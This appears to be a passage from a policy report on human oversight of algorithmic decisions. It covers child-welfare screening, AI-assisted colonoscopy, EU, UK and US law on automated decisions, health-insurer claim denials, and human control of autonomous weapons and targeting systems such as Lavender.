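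After the county introduced the tool, a technical fault caused some database queries to wrongly return zero. A family's past contact with child-welfare services, for example, could drop out of the calculation. Most scores were still right or nearly right, but some were far too low or too high. De-Arteaga and colleagues calculated what the tool should have shown and compared this with what the workers saw and did. Their data covered 11,802 reports from 2015 to 2017.

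| Reports | Share that workers screened in |
|---|---|
| Score of 11 to 15 shown, correct score higher | Almost 60% |
| Score of 11 to 15 shown, correct score the same or lower | About 30% |
| All reports shown as mandatory screen-ins | 66% |
| Reports shown as mandatory by mistake | 57% |

Call workers were good at spotting risk the tool had missed. When the correct score would have made an investigation mandatory, they sent reports for investigation about equally often whatever score they saw, even if the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low. The investigations suggest these overrides were sensible. Among investigated reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, social workers took on more than half of the families whose scores were too low, compared with 15 per cent of the others. Nobody knows what social workers would have found in the families the call workers screened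 out.

Workers were much less likely to correct scores that were too high. They investigated more than half of the reports that the tool had wrongly labelled mandatory, though below the top of the scale an inflated score made little difference to how they treated a report. The "correct" score is only what the tool would have shown with the right inputs, not a measure of whether a child was in danger, so some of the families they investigated may have needed a visit anyway.

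The workers also seem to have worked around the fault without identifying it. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the workers might have detected it if the tool had displayed the inputs behind each score. The hotline case is therefore evidence that people can limit the damage from a fault, but not that they will find and stop it.

Grimon and Mills later tested a child-protection score in a randomised trial in Colorado, described in *Better Together?* (2025). Children fared better, as measured by later hospital treatment for injuries, when workers could see the score. The workers did not simply follow it, and notes from their discussions suggest that it freed them to focus on details in the report that the score left out. The trial compared having a normally functioning tool with having none, so it supports giving workers a score but provides little evidence of how they would cope with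 a broken one.

### Why the hotline staff did better than people in experiments

People coped much worse with bad output in the laboratory. Most participants in the heart-sound trial never mentioned that the AI was getting less reliable. The main difference is probably that Allegheny's workers had other information. They heard the caller and could open the administrative records from which the tool took its inputs. Those records were still correct, because the fault lay in how the tool retrieved them. The radiologists who followed false suggestions had only the mammogram that the AI had supposedly read.

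This may also explain why the hotline staff were best at catching the kind of error that breast-screening readers found hardest to catch. In the British eye-tracking study described earlier, readers became much worse at finding cancers that the AI had failed to mark. Without a mark, a reader has no other reason to look twice at one spot on a mammogram, whereas a hotline worker who hears a caller describe a hungry child has reason for concern whatever the score.

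De-Arteaga and colleagues point to two other conditions, which are that workers had time to look at the records and had learned to screen reports before the tool existed. The tool also gave a score rather than a diagnosis, so workers still had to judge what was happening in the family. Nobody varied these conditions one at a time, so the study cannot show how much each contributed. The stakes also differed, since the hotline workers were dealing with real children.

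The workers' advantage would shrink if the fault were somewhere else. If a clerk had entered the wrong history in the county's records, the same mistake would have misled both the tool and the worker, and the worker could have discovered it only from the call. If the model had given too much weight to a correctly recorded fact, the worker would have had no correct weight to compare it with.

The claims agency's examiners therefore need the original medical records and a way to contact the claimant, because a summary written by the software would omit whatever the software had missed. Spotting a missing stroke in the file also takes a different skill from forecasting who will recover. An examiner who forecasts worse than the software may still see that it has left out a fact as decisive as Meehl's broken leg.

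### Keeping the skill to step in

The hotline workers' earlier training raises a problem that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, but they leave people the parts they cannot work out how to automate. The operator's remaining job is to watch the system and take over when something goes wrong.

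Bainbridge argued that automation makes it harder for people both to monitor a system and to take over from it. People cannot watch closely for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens. Taking over requires practised skills and an up-to-date understanding of the process, and operators who only watch have little chance to maintain either. It is harder still because the system usually fails when conditions are unusual. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training because they get the least practice.

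She also warned that the first people to supervise an automated system rely on skills they learned by doing the work manually, and that their successors will not have those skills. De-Arteaga and colleagues raise the same concern about Allegheny workers who joined after the tool arrived, who might be less able to correct it.

The most direct recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. AI software can mark suspected growths on the screen. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a study by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues at four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. Doctors then used AI for some colonoscopies but not others, depending on the date. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived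 with those done without AI in the three months after.

Before, the 19 doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations. Afterwards, they did so in 22.4 per cent of 648, a fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The doctors were experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so the result is worrying if AI caused it.

The study was observational, and other changes could have caused the fall. Zhou notes that the patients in the two periods differed, that the researchers did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, and that it is unclear whether chance alone determined who was examined without AI in the second period. The fall is more striking because the second group contained more men, who have more adenomas on average, which should have raised the detection rate. However, the number of advanced adenomas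 per examination hardly changed, and doctors found eight cancers in the second period compared with six in the first. Sánchez considers the study an early signal that does not show any lasting loss of skill.

A Norwegian trial has since tested what happens when doctors lose access to the AI. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured how often a doctor found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

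| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. The experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp afterwards were 0.93 times their odds before (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The equivalent figure for adenomas in the Polish study was 0.69, which is below that interval.

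Both results may be right. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI in their other examinations, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Doctors who alternate between working with and without AI may search less actively on days without it, then recover the habit once they stop using it altogether. But the AI never improved the experienced Norwegian doctors' results, so they may not have relied on it enough to lose any skill. The less experienced doctors were still learning, which could have hidden a loss of skill, and some performed very few examinations in the last phase.

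Okumura and colleagues collected three years of Japanese data, which also showed no decline in doctors' performance in examinations without AI. A letter about their study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), raises a different possible harm. Doctors found more than twice as many invasive cancers per examination without AI as with it, and the letter suggests that the software may distract them with trivial growths. That would be a serious problem, but invasive cancers are not usually easy to overlook. The study was also observational, so the patients may have differed in ways that the researchers did not measure.

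Even a real loss of unaided skill would not by itself justify giving up the software. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7 per cent of examinations with AI and 36.7 per cent without it, a gain of 8 points. If a hospital gained 8 points whenever it used AI and lost 6 whenever it did not, its overall detection rate would rise as long as it used AI in more than 6 / (8 + 6), or about 43 per cent, of examinations. However, Budzyń and colleagues raise the possibility that doctors in some of those trials had already lost unaided skill through using AI, in which case the comparison would overstate the gain.

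The hospital's more serious mistake would be to count on its doctors as a backup without checking whether they can still do the work unaided. An approval rule at the claims agency carries the same risk, because examiners practise reading the software's proposals rather than deciding claims. Under human-as-lead, each examiner reaches her own provisional decision first, so she uses the skill on every claim and the agency can see from the log whether it is declining.

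An agency that keeps the approval rule could give examiners some of that practice by withholding the software's proposal on 100 of every 1,000 claims. If examiners alone err on 10 per cent of claims and the approval process errs on 5 per cent, this would add about five errors. The agency could avoid some of them by running the software after the examiner has decided and having a colleague review the claims on which the two disagree. New examiners would need more of this practice than colleagues who had decided claims for years before the software arrived.

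### What caseworkers and statistical monitoring can each find

A supporter of automation can reply that statistical monitoring finds faults sooner than caseworkers do, which is true of many faults. In Allegheny, the call workers compensated for the fault one family at a time, but a simple program that counted how often each input was zero could probably have detected it within days.

The blind sampling described earlier can also reveal a general rise in the error rate that no single examiner would notice, but it is likely to miss rare faults. If the software confuses two people with the same name in one claim out of 1,000, a sample of 200 decisions has an 82 per cent chance of containing no such case. An examiner who interviews one of the affected claimants could spot the mistake within minutes.

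| Fault | Caseworker who can see the original evidence | Statistical monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Missing inputs, as in Allegheny | Often visible in a single file | Quick to find if someone tracks the inputs |
| Poor accuracy overall, as with the Epic Sepsis Model | Hard to see one case at a time | Visible once outcomes are known |
| Wrong target, such as cost of care in place of illness | Hard to see one case at a time | Invisible in the prediction errors; an auditor has to compare scores with a better measure of illness |
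| Unlawful rule, as in Robodebt | Visible if the caseworker compares the result with payslips and the law | Invisible if the check is whether the software follows its rules |
| Rare mistake about one person | Often visible | Usually missed |

The Ombudsman's 2017 investigation of Robodebt shows the danger of checking software only against its own rules. The investigation concluded that the system's rules reflected the law and that the debts were accurate given the available information. But that information was an annual total, and a recipient's payslips could show that the fortnightly figures were wrong. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) lists the Ombudsman's office among several institutions that failed to hinder the scheme.

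Monitoring also depends on someone choosing what to measure. An agency that tracks error rates will not notice a new kind of harm, such as letters that frighten people into abandoning valid claims, until someone like a caseworker or claimant reports it.

Examiners' reports are most useful when the agency pools them. Suppose a fault deletes the medical history from 20 of 1,000 claims, and ten examiners handle 100 claims each. Each examiner meets about two such files and may correct them as isolated slips. A colleague who reads all the override reasons together will find 20 with the same cause and can then search for files that the examiners missed.

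The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a body to monitor and audit automated decisions, better ways for frontline staff to report problems, and a system for bringing tribunal decisions with wider legal significance to senior officials. At the claims agency, whoever receives these reports should also have the power to suspend the software, so that the agency does not keep correcting individual claims while the same fault causes errors in new ones.

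## What the law requires of the person

Some laws require a person to take part in decisions, so an organisation cannot always choose freely among these designs. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) usually requires at least human approval, while the EU's AI Act mostly requires that a person be able to step in. In the UK, organisations can now often choose between involving a person and letting people challenge the result afterwards. California comes closest to requiring human leadership, but only when a health insurer wants to refuse, delay or change care. None of these laws requires a centaur team, and some make one hard to run.

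### Article 22 and the credit score

Article 22 of the GDPR protects people from decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing someone a social benefit has a legal effect. The GDPR's examples of similarly significant effects are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention.

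An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes it necessary, if a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person give their point of view, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

According to Rijo (2026) in *Explaining automated decision-making*, European data protection authorities interpreted Article 22 in 2017 as a prohibition, so an organisation can break it even if nobody objects. They also required human involvement to be more than a token, so a decision still falls under the article if the reviewer rubber-stamps every score. Where no exception applies, the article therefore requires an approval rule with a reviewer who really considers the case, though the reviewer need not frame the question or judge the case before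 seeing the score.

The person also has to act before the decision takes effect. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority announced a fine of almost €825 million against Uber, whose systems had automatically suspended drivers over suspected fraud or low customer ratings. Drivers with persistently low ratings could lose their accounts permanently. The authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said, "These decisions should first have been reviewed by a human" (Xinhua, *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations*, 2026). The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered incidents between 2018 and 2022, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber has stopped the practice and appealed against the fine.

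Article 22 is harder to apply when one company produces the score and another acts on it. The EU's Court of Justice addressed this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) calls the court's first chance to interpret the article. In that case, a lender refused a loan to a woman, "OQ", after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the inputs and their weights secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

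The German court that referred the case saw a problem with this defence. If only the lender made a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the lender could not, because it did not know how SCHUFA had produced it. The Court of Justice ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it (quoted by Michalsons) to make, carry out or end a contract. It then sent the case back to the German court to decide whether a national exemption applied.

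The ruling makes it harder for a company to avoid Article 22 by pointing to a person who acts later in the process. But the Court did not say what percentage of decisions must follow the score for a lender to "draw strongly" on it. Even when a lender almost always follows the score, its loan officers might have reached the same decisions without it.

In a second case, in 2025, the Court ruled that organisations must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied. An organisation that wants to protect a trade secret can't refuse to answer, and must instead submit its claim to the authority or court. People affected by automated decisions therefore have a right to some explanation from the organisation, and an examiner's signature of approval alone would not provide it.

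Article 22 may change. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected to the European Commission's proposal to stop treating it as a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi noted in *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that an early draft from the Council, which represents member states, seemed to have dropped the change. The Council agreed its negotiating position in October 2026, and White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that negotiations with the other EU institutions come next.

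### Article 14 of the AI Act

The AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include software that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits. The table applies the text in the European Commission's *Article 14* to the claims agency.

| Clause | Requirement | At the claims agency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Providers must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use | The software company supplies a screen that shows what the software did with each file |
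| 2 | Oversight must aim to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the Act's other safeguards | Examiners supplement testing and good data |
| 3 | Oversight must suit the risk, the system's autonomy and its setting; the provider builds it in or specifies what the user organisation should do | The company builds in a delay before refusals and tells the agency how to use it |
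| 4(a) | Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits and watch for faults | Examiners know that the software can't read handwriting |
| 4(b) | They must be able to remain aware of automation bias | Training covers the tendency to over-rely on scores |
| 4(c) | They must be able to interpret the output correctly | Examiners know that a score of 60 per cent still leaves a 40 per cent chance that the claimant is entitled |
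| 4(d) | They must be able to decide not to use the system in a particular case, or to disregard, override or reverse its output | An examiner can pay a claimant with a high score |
| 4(e) | They must be able to intervene or stop the system safely | Someone can halt all refusals |
| 5 | Nobody may act on a remote biometric identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it | Does not apply |

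Only clause 5 requires approval before each decision, and EU or national law can waive its second check for police, migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider it disproportionate. The other clauses require that people be able to understand, override and stop the system, but don't require them to consider every case. A supervisor who watches automated decisions and can halt them might therefore be enough, though clause 3 could justify a stricter arrangement for refusals of disability benefit.

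Article 14 is mainly about how providers build and supply the system. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the duties of organisations that use it. These organisations must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and tell people when a high-risk system helps decide their case. They must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a serious enough risk.

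These duties address several causes of failed review, such as too little training and no power to override. But neither article sets a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. Awareness of automation bias also seems a weak remedy, since planted errors still misled the physicians in the trial despite their 20 hours of AI training. McClune (2026), in *AI’s human in the loop means you*, complains that nobody has said exactly how companies should provide this oversight or who the overseer should be.

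An amendment to the EU AI Act also gave organisations more time to comply. It moved the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and benefits, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For AI in regulated products, the date is now 2 August 2028.

Systems in use before the relevant date are generally exempt until their designs change significantly. However, the amending regulation, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires providers and users of systems intended for public authorities to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. If the claims agency already has its software and doesn't change the design, Article 14 may not protect its examiners until then. Article 22 of the GDPR applies in the meantime.

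### The United Kingdom's move to safeguards

The UK kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D from 5 February 2026. Organisations may now generally make significant decisions by software alone if they tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and ask for human intervention. According to Inside Privacy, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, describes this as a move from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards".

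The new law therefore requires none of the three designs for most decisions. An organisation can use software alone and involve a person only when someone asks for one. But using software alone remains restricted for decisions based on special category data, which includes health data. The organisation needs either the explicit consent of the person affected or a substantial public interest. If it relies on public interest, the decision must also be required or authorised by law, or be necessary for a contract.

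Article 22A treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The draft criteria in the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) explain what would count as meaningful. The person should:

- review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome
- be able to influence that outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change it
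- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks
- take account of the data and factors behind the decision.

The ICO expects meaningful human involvement every time an organisation makes a decision about someone. Spot checks count only for the cases someone actually checks, and designing the system or entering the data does not count. In one of the ICO's examples, a clocking-in system flags an employee who is often late, and an HR manager reviews the record before deciding to issue a warning. The manager's involvement is meaningful even though the system started the process and supplied the evidence. The criteria therefore require serious human approval but not human leadership.

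The ICO's guidance on automated decisions is not yet final. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026, and the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), dated 13 November, still listed the guidance as forthcoming. The ICO also asked companies for evidence about AI agents by 20 November to help it write a statutory code on AI and automated decisions (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*).

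Employers often misjudge whether their decisions are solely automated. Between March 2025 and January 2026, the ICO spoke to more than 30 employers about automated recruitment. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that most of them thought their tools only supported human decisions, but the evidence indicated that the decisions were solely automated.

In one case study, a manager uses software that marks job applicants red, amber or green. The manager was trained to review every score, but looks closely only at the green applicants, reviews some of the amber ones and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO counts those rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button. Only the successful applicants get a human decision, although the rejected ones are more likely to want an explanation.

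The employers took part voluntarily, so they may not be typical. If they are more careful than most, the problem is more common than the ICO found. Their confusion also casts doubt on the official figures. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites a survey in which only 1 per cent of UK businesses handling digital personal data reported using automated decision-making in 2024. The ICO infers that actual use is low because many systems keep some human involvement. But if businesses count a glance as human involvement, as many of these employers did, the survey would miss their use of automated decision-making.

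The law also gives employers a reason to claim that a person is involved, since they then don't have to provide the safeguards for automated decisions. If a manager has barely considered a rejected applicant, the applicant may not know that there is an automated decision to contest. The applicant could be better off if the employer properly labelled the decision as automated.

### American insurers and California's rule for clinicians

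The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 22. California's privacy regulator has written rules on automated decision-making technology, with duties that start on 1 January 2027. But disputes over health insurance are a more direct test of what a person has to do.

In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the insurer Cigna used software called PxDx to identify claims that did not match its list of approved tests and treatments for a condition. Company doctors then signed the denials in batches. According to internal documents ProPublica obtained, they rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Spending ten minutes on each of 300,000 claims would have taken 50,000 hours, compared with about 100 hours at that speed.

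Cigna disputes this account. It says that PxDx is a simple sorting tool for speeding up payment of common, low-cost claims, and that the reviews happen after treatment, so they do not deny anyone care. Patients have sued, and in March 2025 a federal judge in California allowed part of their case to proceed.

Families suing UnitedHealth allege that it stopped paying for care that patients still needed. The company's nH Predict software estimates how long an older patient will need care in a place such as a nursing home after leaving hospital. The families say that UnitedHealth used these estimates to override treating doctors, and that it pressed staff to keep stays within 1 per cent of the prediction, which is a margin of less than five hours for a predicted stay of 20 days. UnitedHealth says that the tool only helps to plan care, and that physicians make coverage decisions under Medicare's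 criteria.

The families also allege that nH Predict has an error rate above 90 per cent, because more than nine in ten of the denials that patients appealed were reversed. But we can't infer the error rate for all denials from those appeals, because according to the complaint only about 0.2 per cent of patients appeal. Out of 100,000 denials, patients would appeal about 200 and win more than 180, while the other 99,800 would go untested. Many of those could be wrong too, since a frail patient may lack the strength to appeal, but we can't tell from the appeals how many.

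In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims but allowed two to proceed, both based on the insurance contract. The insurer had told patients in its policy documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions, so in this case the duty to involve a person may come from that promise. Neither this ruling nor the one on Cigna decided whether the allegations were true.

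California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, would address both kinds of allegation. A health insurer's software may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues may do that, after considering the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances. The software used in these reviews may not rely solely on data about groups of patients. A doctor who signed a batch of such denials without opening the files would break the rule.

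The law comes close to requiring human-as-lead because the clinician must consult evidence about the patient and make her own decision. But she may still read the software's proposed denial first, and the law does not guarantee her enough time. It also generally does not apply to the plans in the UnitedHealth case, which are private Medicare plans, because federal law overrides most state rules for them. Federal guidance separately requires those insurers to base decisions on the individual patient's circumstances and allows an algorithm only to assist.

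### Green's objection

Ben Green thinks rules like these wrongly assume that people can reliably correct or control an algorithm. In his 2021 paper on human oversight, he examined 41 policies on government algorithms. Some restricted solely automated decisions, some insisted that officials keep their discretion, and others required meaningful human input. All of them relied on people to correct or control the algorithm, but Green found little evidence that people can do so reliably.

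If they can't, their effort is wasted, and an agency that wants a controversial tool can still answer every complaint about its accuracy or fairness by pointing to the official who has the final say. The public may then accept a tool that it would have rejected if no official were involved. SCHUFA similarly defended itself by referring OQ to lenders who could not have explained her score.

Green proposes that institutions justify the tool in two stages before using it. First, an agency would have to show that an algorithm is suitable for the decision and produce evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public and its representatives would then review that justification. Before the software handled a real claim, the claims agency would have to measure how many planted errors its examiners catch and how many correct proposals they overturn. If the examiners caught too few errors,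 the agency could not fix the problem by adding a rule that an examiner will review every decision.

Supporters of the existing rules can reply that the AI Act already treats oversight as one safeguard among others. Clause 2 of Article 14 concerns risks that remain after providers have met their other duties, which include managing risks, checking data and testing accuracy. This weakens the criticism that the Act relies on the overseer to make up for a bad system, but the Act still doesn't require evidence that the overseer can catch the remaining errors.

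Another reply is that people sometimes catch errors, as the hotline workers in Allegheny did. Green's proposal allows for this, because an agency whose staff have independent evidence and enough time should be able to show that their oversight works. The disagreement is then about who has to prove whether oversight works. Article 22 lets an agency start using a system with a plausible reviewer in place and wait for a regulator to object, while Green would make the agency prove its case first.

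The most serious difficulty for Green is that institutions can fail too. A public review of Robodebt, for example, would have depended on what officials disclosed, and one of them misled colleagues about the scheme. The review would also have examined the scheme as a whole, so it could not have established that one student's debt was wrong. An individual right to human review gives her a way to challenge the debt when the institution's own checks have failed.

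The ICO's findings suggest that the two approaches should be combined. The findings support Green's claim that a requirement for human involvement often produces only nominal involvement. But the ICO could discover this only because the law distinguishes nominal from meaningful involvement and gives a regulator reason to check which one is happening.

### What the claims agency could lawfully do

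The agency uses health data to decide disability claims. In the EU, it could therefore automate these decisions only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. The UK restriction is similar. Consent is a poor basis here, because someone who needs the benefit can hardly refuse. The table shows the position if no statute authorises automated decisions. The last column applies a hypothetical rule for benefits, modelled on California's.

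| Arrangement | EU Article 22 and UK rules | AI Act Article 14 | Rule like SB 1120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software refuses, claimant can appeal | Unlawful | Possibly enough, if someone can monitor and stop it | Unlawful |
| Refusals go out unless an examiner objects within 24 hours | Lawful only for files that an examiner really considers | Possibly enough | Unlawful |
| Examiner approves or rejects each proposal | Lawful if the review is meaningful | Enough, with training and authority | Lawful only if she considers the claimant's own history and circumstances |
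| Examiner leads | Lawful | Enough, with training and authority | Lawful |
| Fixed average of examiner's and software's estimates | Doubtful without a power to override | Enough only if someone can override the result | Unlawful if the formula can refuse a claim |
| Software settles straightforward claims, examiners decide the rest | Unlawful for the claims that software settles | Possibly enough | Lawful if software only makes awards |

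The fixed average may not meet the criteria, because an examiner whose estimate counts for 31 per cent influences the outcome but has no authority to change it. The ICO might treat her estimate as just another input. The agency could meet the criteria by letting her override the average, but that would bring back the approval rule.

Letting software make awards while examiners check only refusals also raises a legal problem, because the ICO counts approving a benefit as a significant decision too. Suppose the software proposes 700 awards and 35 are wrong. Examiners who catch 40 per cent of the errors and overturn 3 per cent of the correct proposals would stop 14 wrongful payments but refuse about 20 people who were entitled. If a wrongful payment counts as one unit of harm and a wrongful refusal as three, the review would prevent 14 units and cause about 60. A legislature could avoid this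 by authorising automated awards and requiring that people decide refusals, the same division that California makes for medical care.

To defend an approval rule, the agency would need evidence that its human review is meaningful. The override rate would not be enough, because a good reviewer may override the AI so rarely that a regulator mistakes her for a rubber stamp.

Provisional decisions would make better evidence. In the human-led workflow, the examiner and the software agree on 710 of 1,000 claims before she sees its score. If she then adopts the software's answer in 260 of the 290 disagreements, her final decisions match it 97 per cent of the time, but she has changed only 260 of them after seeing the score. The agency could show a court those 260 cases and her reasons for each change. Without the provisional decisions, it would have only the 97 per cent figure, and could not show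 whether she had decided 710 of those claims for herself or copied the software's answer in all 970.

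## Decisions too fast or too many to take one at a time: weapons and AI agents

An examiner who leads the decision on a benefit claim may need 45 minutes to make it. A crew defending a ship against missiles has seconds, and someone supervising AI agents may face hundreds of proposed actions an hour. When decisions come this fast or in such numbers, people may have to do most of their leading before individual cases arise.

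If n decisions arrive each hour and a reviewer needs s seconds for each, the work takes n × s / 3,600 reviewers. An organisation can handle a high volume of decisions by hiring more reviewers, but this does not help when a decision must be made faster than one person can judge it.

Suppose a ship's radar detects ten missiles 15 kilometres away, flying at 300 metres per second. They will arrive in 50 seconds. If an operator needs 20 seconds to check a target, one operator can check two missiles and five operators can check all ten. If the missiles fly at 1,700 metres per second, they arrive in about nine seconds, and adding operators doesn't help because none of them can finish a check in time. In practice operators have even less time, because the ship's interceptors need time to reach the missiles.

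### Centaur and minotaur warfare

Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argued in 2016 that teams of people and machines would usually fight better than either alone. He called this teamwork "centaur warfighting". His CNAS paper *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* separates three roles a person can have in an attack. An essential operator is needed for the weapon to hit its target. A moral agent judges whether the attack is justified, given the likely harm to civilians. A fail-safe steps in if the weapon malfunctions or circumstances change.

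In April 1999, the American crew of an F-15E over Serbia had all three roles at once. They launched a guided weapon at coordinates where commanders expected a mobile radar, and an officer on board steered the weapon using a camera in its nose. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture sharpened and showed what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the officer steered the weapon into an empty field. Nine seconds were enough because the crew was watching a single target and had a live picture that the planners lacked.

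Scharre expects machines to take over the operator's role, often with greater accuracy, and wants people to remain moral agents and fail-safes. His example is C-RAM, a gun system that protects American bases from rockets and mortar shells. Its radars track each incoming round, and its computer prevents it from firing near friendly aircraft. A person then confirms the target and presses a button to authorise the shot. Scharre calls this a centaur, but by this report's definitions it is human-in-the-loop approval.

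Sparrow and Henschke (2023), in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, reply that the machine will often be in charge. AI has improved faster at planning and choosing targets than robots have at crossing mud or loading shells, so armies will find it easier to automate a commander's decisions than a soldier's physical work. Amazon's warehouses already work this way, with algorithms assigning workers items to fetch and directing them to each one.

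Sparrow and Henschke also expect the machine's advice to become, in effect, an order. It may draw on data from drones and satellites that a soldier cannot see, so ignoring it puts comrades at risk. An army that waits for human decisions may also lose to one that does not. They suspect that C-RAM is already a minotaur, because its operator is unlikely to refuse a shot.

They give no figures on how often operators refuse. An army could measure this by inserting false targets into drills, much as airports test baggage screeners. Their longer-range prediction of AI generals depends on accurate simulations of real war, which they acknowledge do not yet exist.

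Scharre's appeal to chess is less convincing now than when he made it. He had already noted in the original report that a player with less than a minute per move added nothing to a computer and might introduce errors. In a 2023 US Army War College podcast with Sparrow, he agreed that people no longer add any value in chess. This weakens the claim that mixed teams will always be more accurate. It weakens the case for keeping a human as a moral agent or fail-safe less, because a person can fill either role without aiming better than the machine.

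There are also ethical arguments for and against minotaur teams. They might save soldiers' lives, but a machine that sends people to their deaths seems to treat them as mere tools. Sparrow and Henschke note that human generals also send soldiers to their deaths, so it is hard to limit this objection to machines. They expect the law to deal with the responsibility gap by holding someone further up the chain of command responsible.

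They also concede that who is in charge depends on which level of command one considers. Soldiers who take orders from an AI squad leader are part of a minotaur, but a human officer may have chosen the squad's objective and limits.

### Missile defence and human targets

At least 30 countries have defensive weapons that can fire at incoming rockets or missiles without waiting for approval, while a person watches and can intervene. Scharre considers their value clear. A large attack could overwhelm human operators, and the weapons fire at objects rather than people. They protect ships, bases and vehicles where people are present and can physically disable a weapon that malfunctions.

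Operators can be useful in this role even if they are poor at checking individual shots. During the 2003 Iraq war, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F-18, although people were in the loop both times. Scharre blames unwarranted trust in the automation. But once the crews realised something was wrong, they stopped the system. A fully autonomous battery might have kept firing at friendly aircraft until it ran out of missiles.

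The damage from such a fault depends on how fast the weapon fires and how long people take to stop it. If it fires every five seconds and the crew needs a minute to notice the fault and intervene, it can fire 12 times. If it needs new authorisation after every three shots, it can fire only three times before someone has to authorise more, however slowly the crew reacts.

Testing alone cannot remove this risk. Even a weapon that wrongly attacks in only one of every 10,000 encounters with friendly aircraft would make about 200 wrong attacks in a campaign with two million such encounters.

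The argument from speed is much weaker when the targets are people. An attacker running at 5 metres per second takes a minute to cover 300 metres, while the faster missiles cover 15 kilometres in nine seconds. Scharre therefore doubts that fully autonomous weapons against people have much military use. Deciding whether to fire is also harder, because a missile's path shows that it threatens the ship, but a person with a rifle may be a fighter, a guard or someone about to surrender.

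### Lavender

An army that chooses human targets from a list often has more time than a ship's crew, but may not use it. In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 and Local Call published an investigation by Yuval Abraham into Lavender, a system that the Israeli army reportedly used in Gaza. Fortune (2024) summarised the claims, but could not verify the sources' accounts. Lavender reportedly scored people from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants, marked as many as 37,000 people, and was about 90 per cent accurate.

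In the investigation quoted by Longreads' *Lavender* (2024), one source said that human staff often served only as a "rubber stamp" and spent about "20 seconds" on a target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male. Abraham's interview with Democracy Now! describes a second system, "Where's Daddy?", which tracked people on the list to their homes, where their families were also at risk.

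The Israeli army disputes this. It told the *Guardian* that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack. Its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and to assess the expected military advantage and harm to civilians. It also denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

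If the sources are right, the checks could have caught very few errors. At 90 per cent accuracy, 3,700 of 37,000 marks would be wrong. Confirming that a target is male would catch women marked by mistake, but not men wrongly marked as militants, however carefully the reviewer checked.

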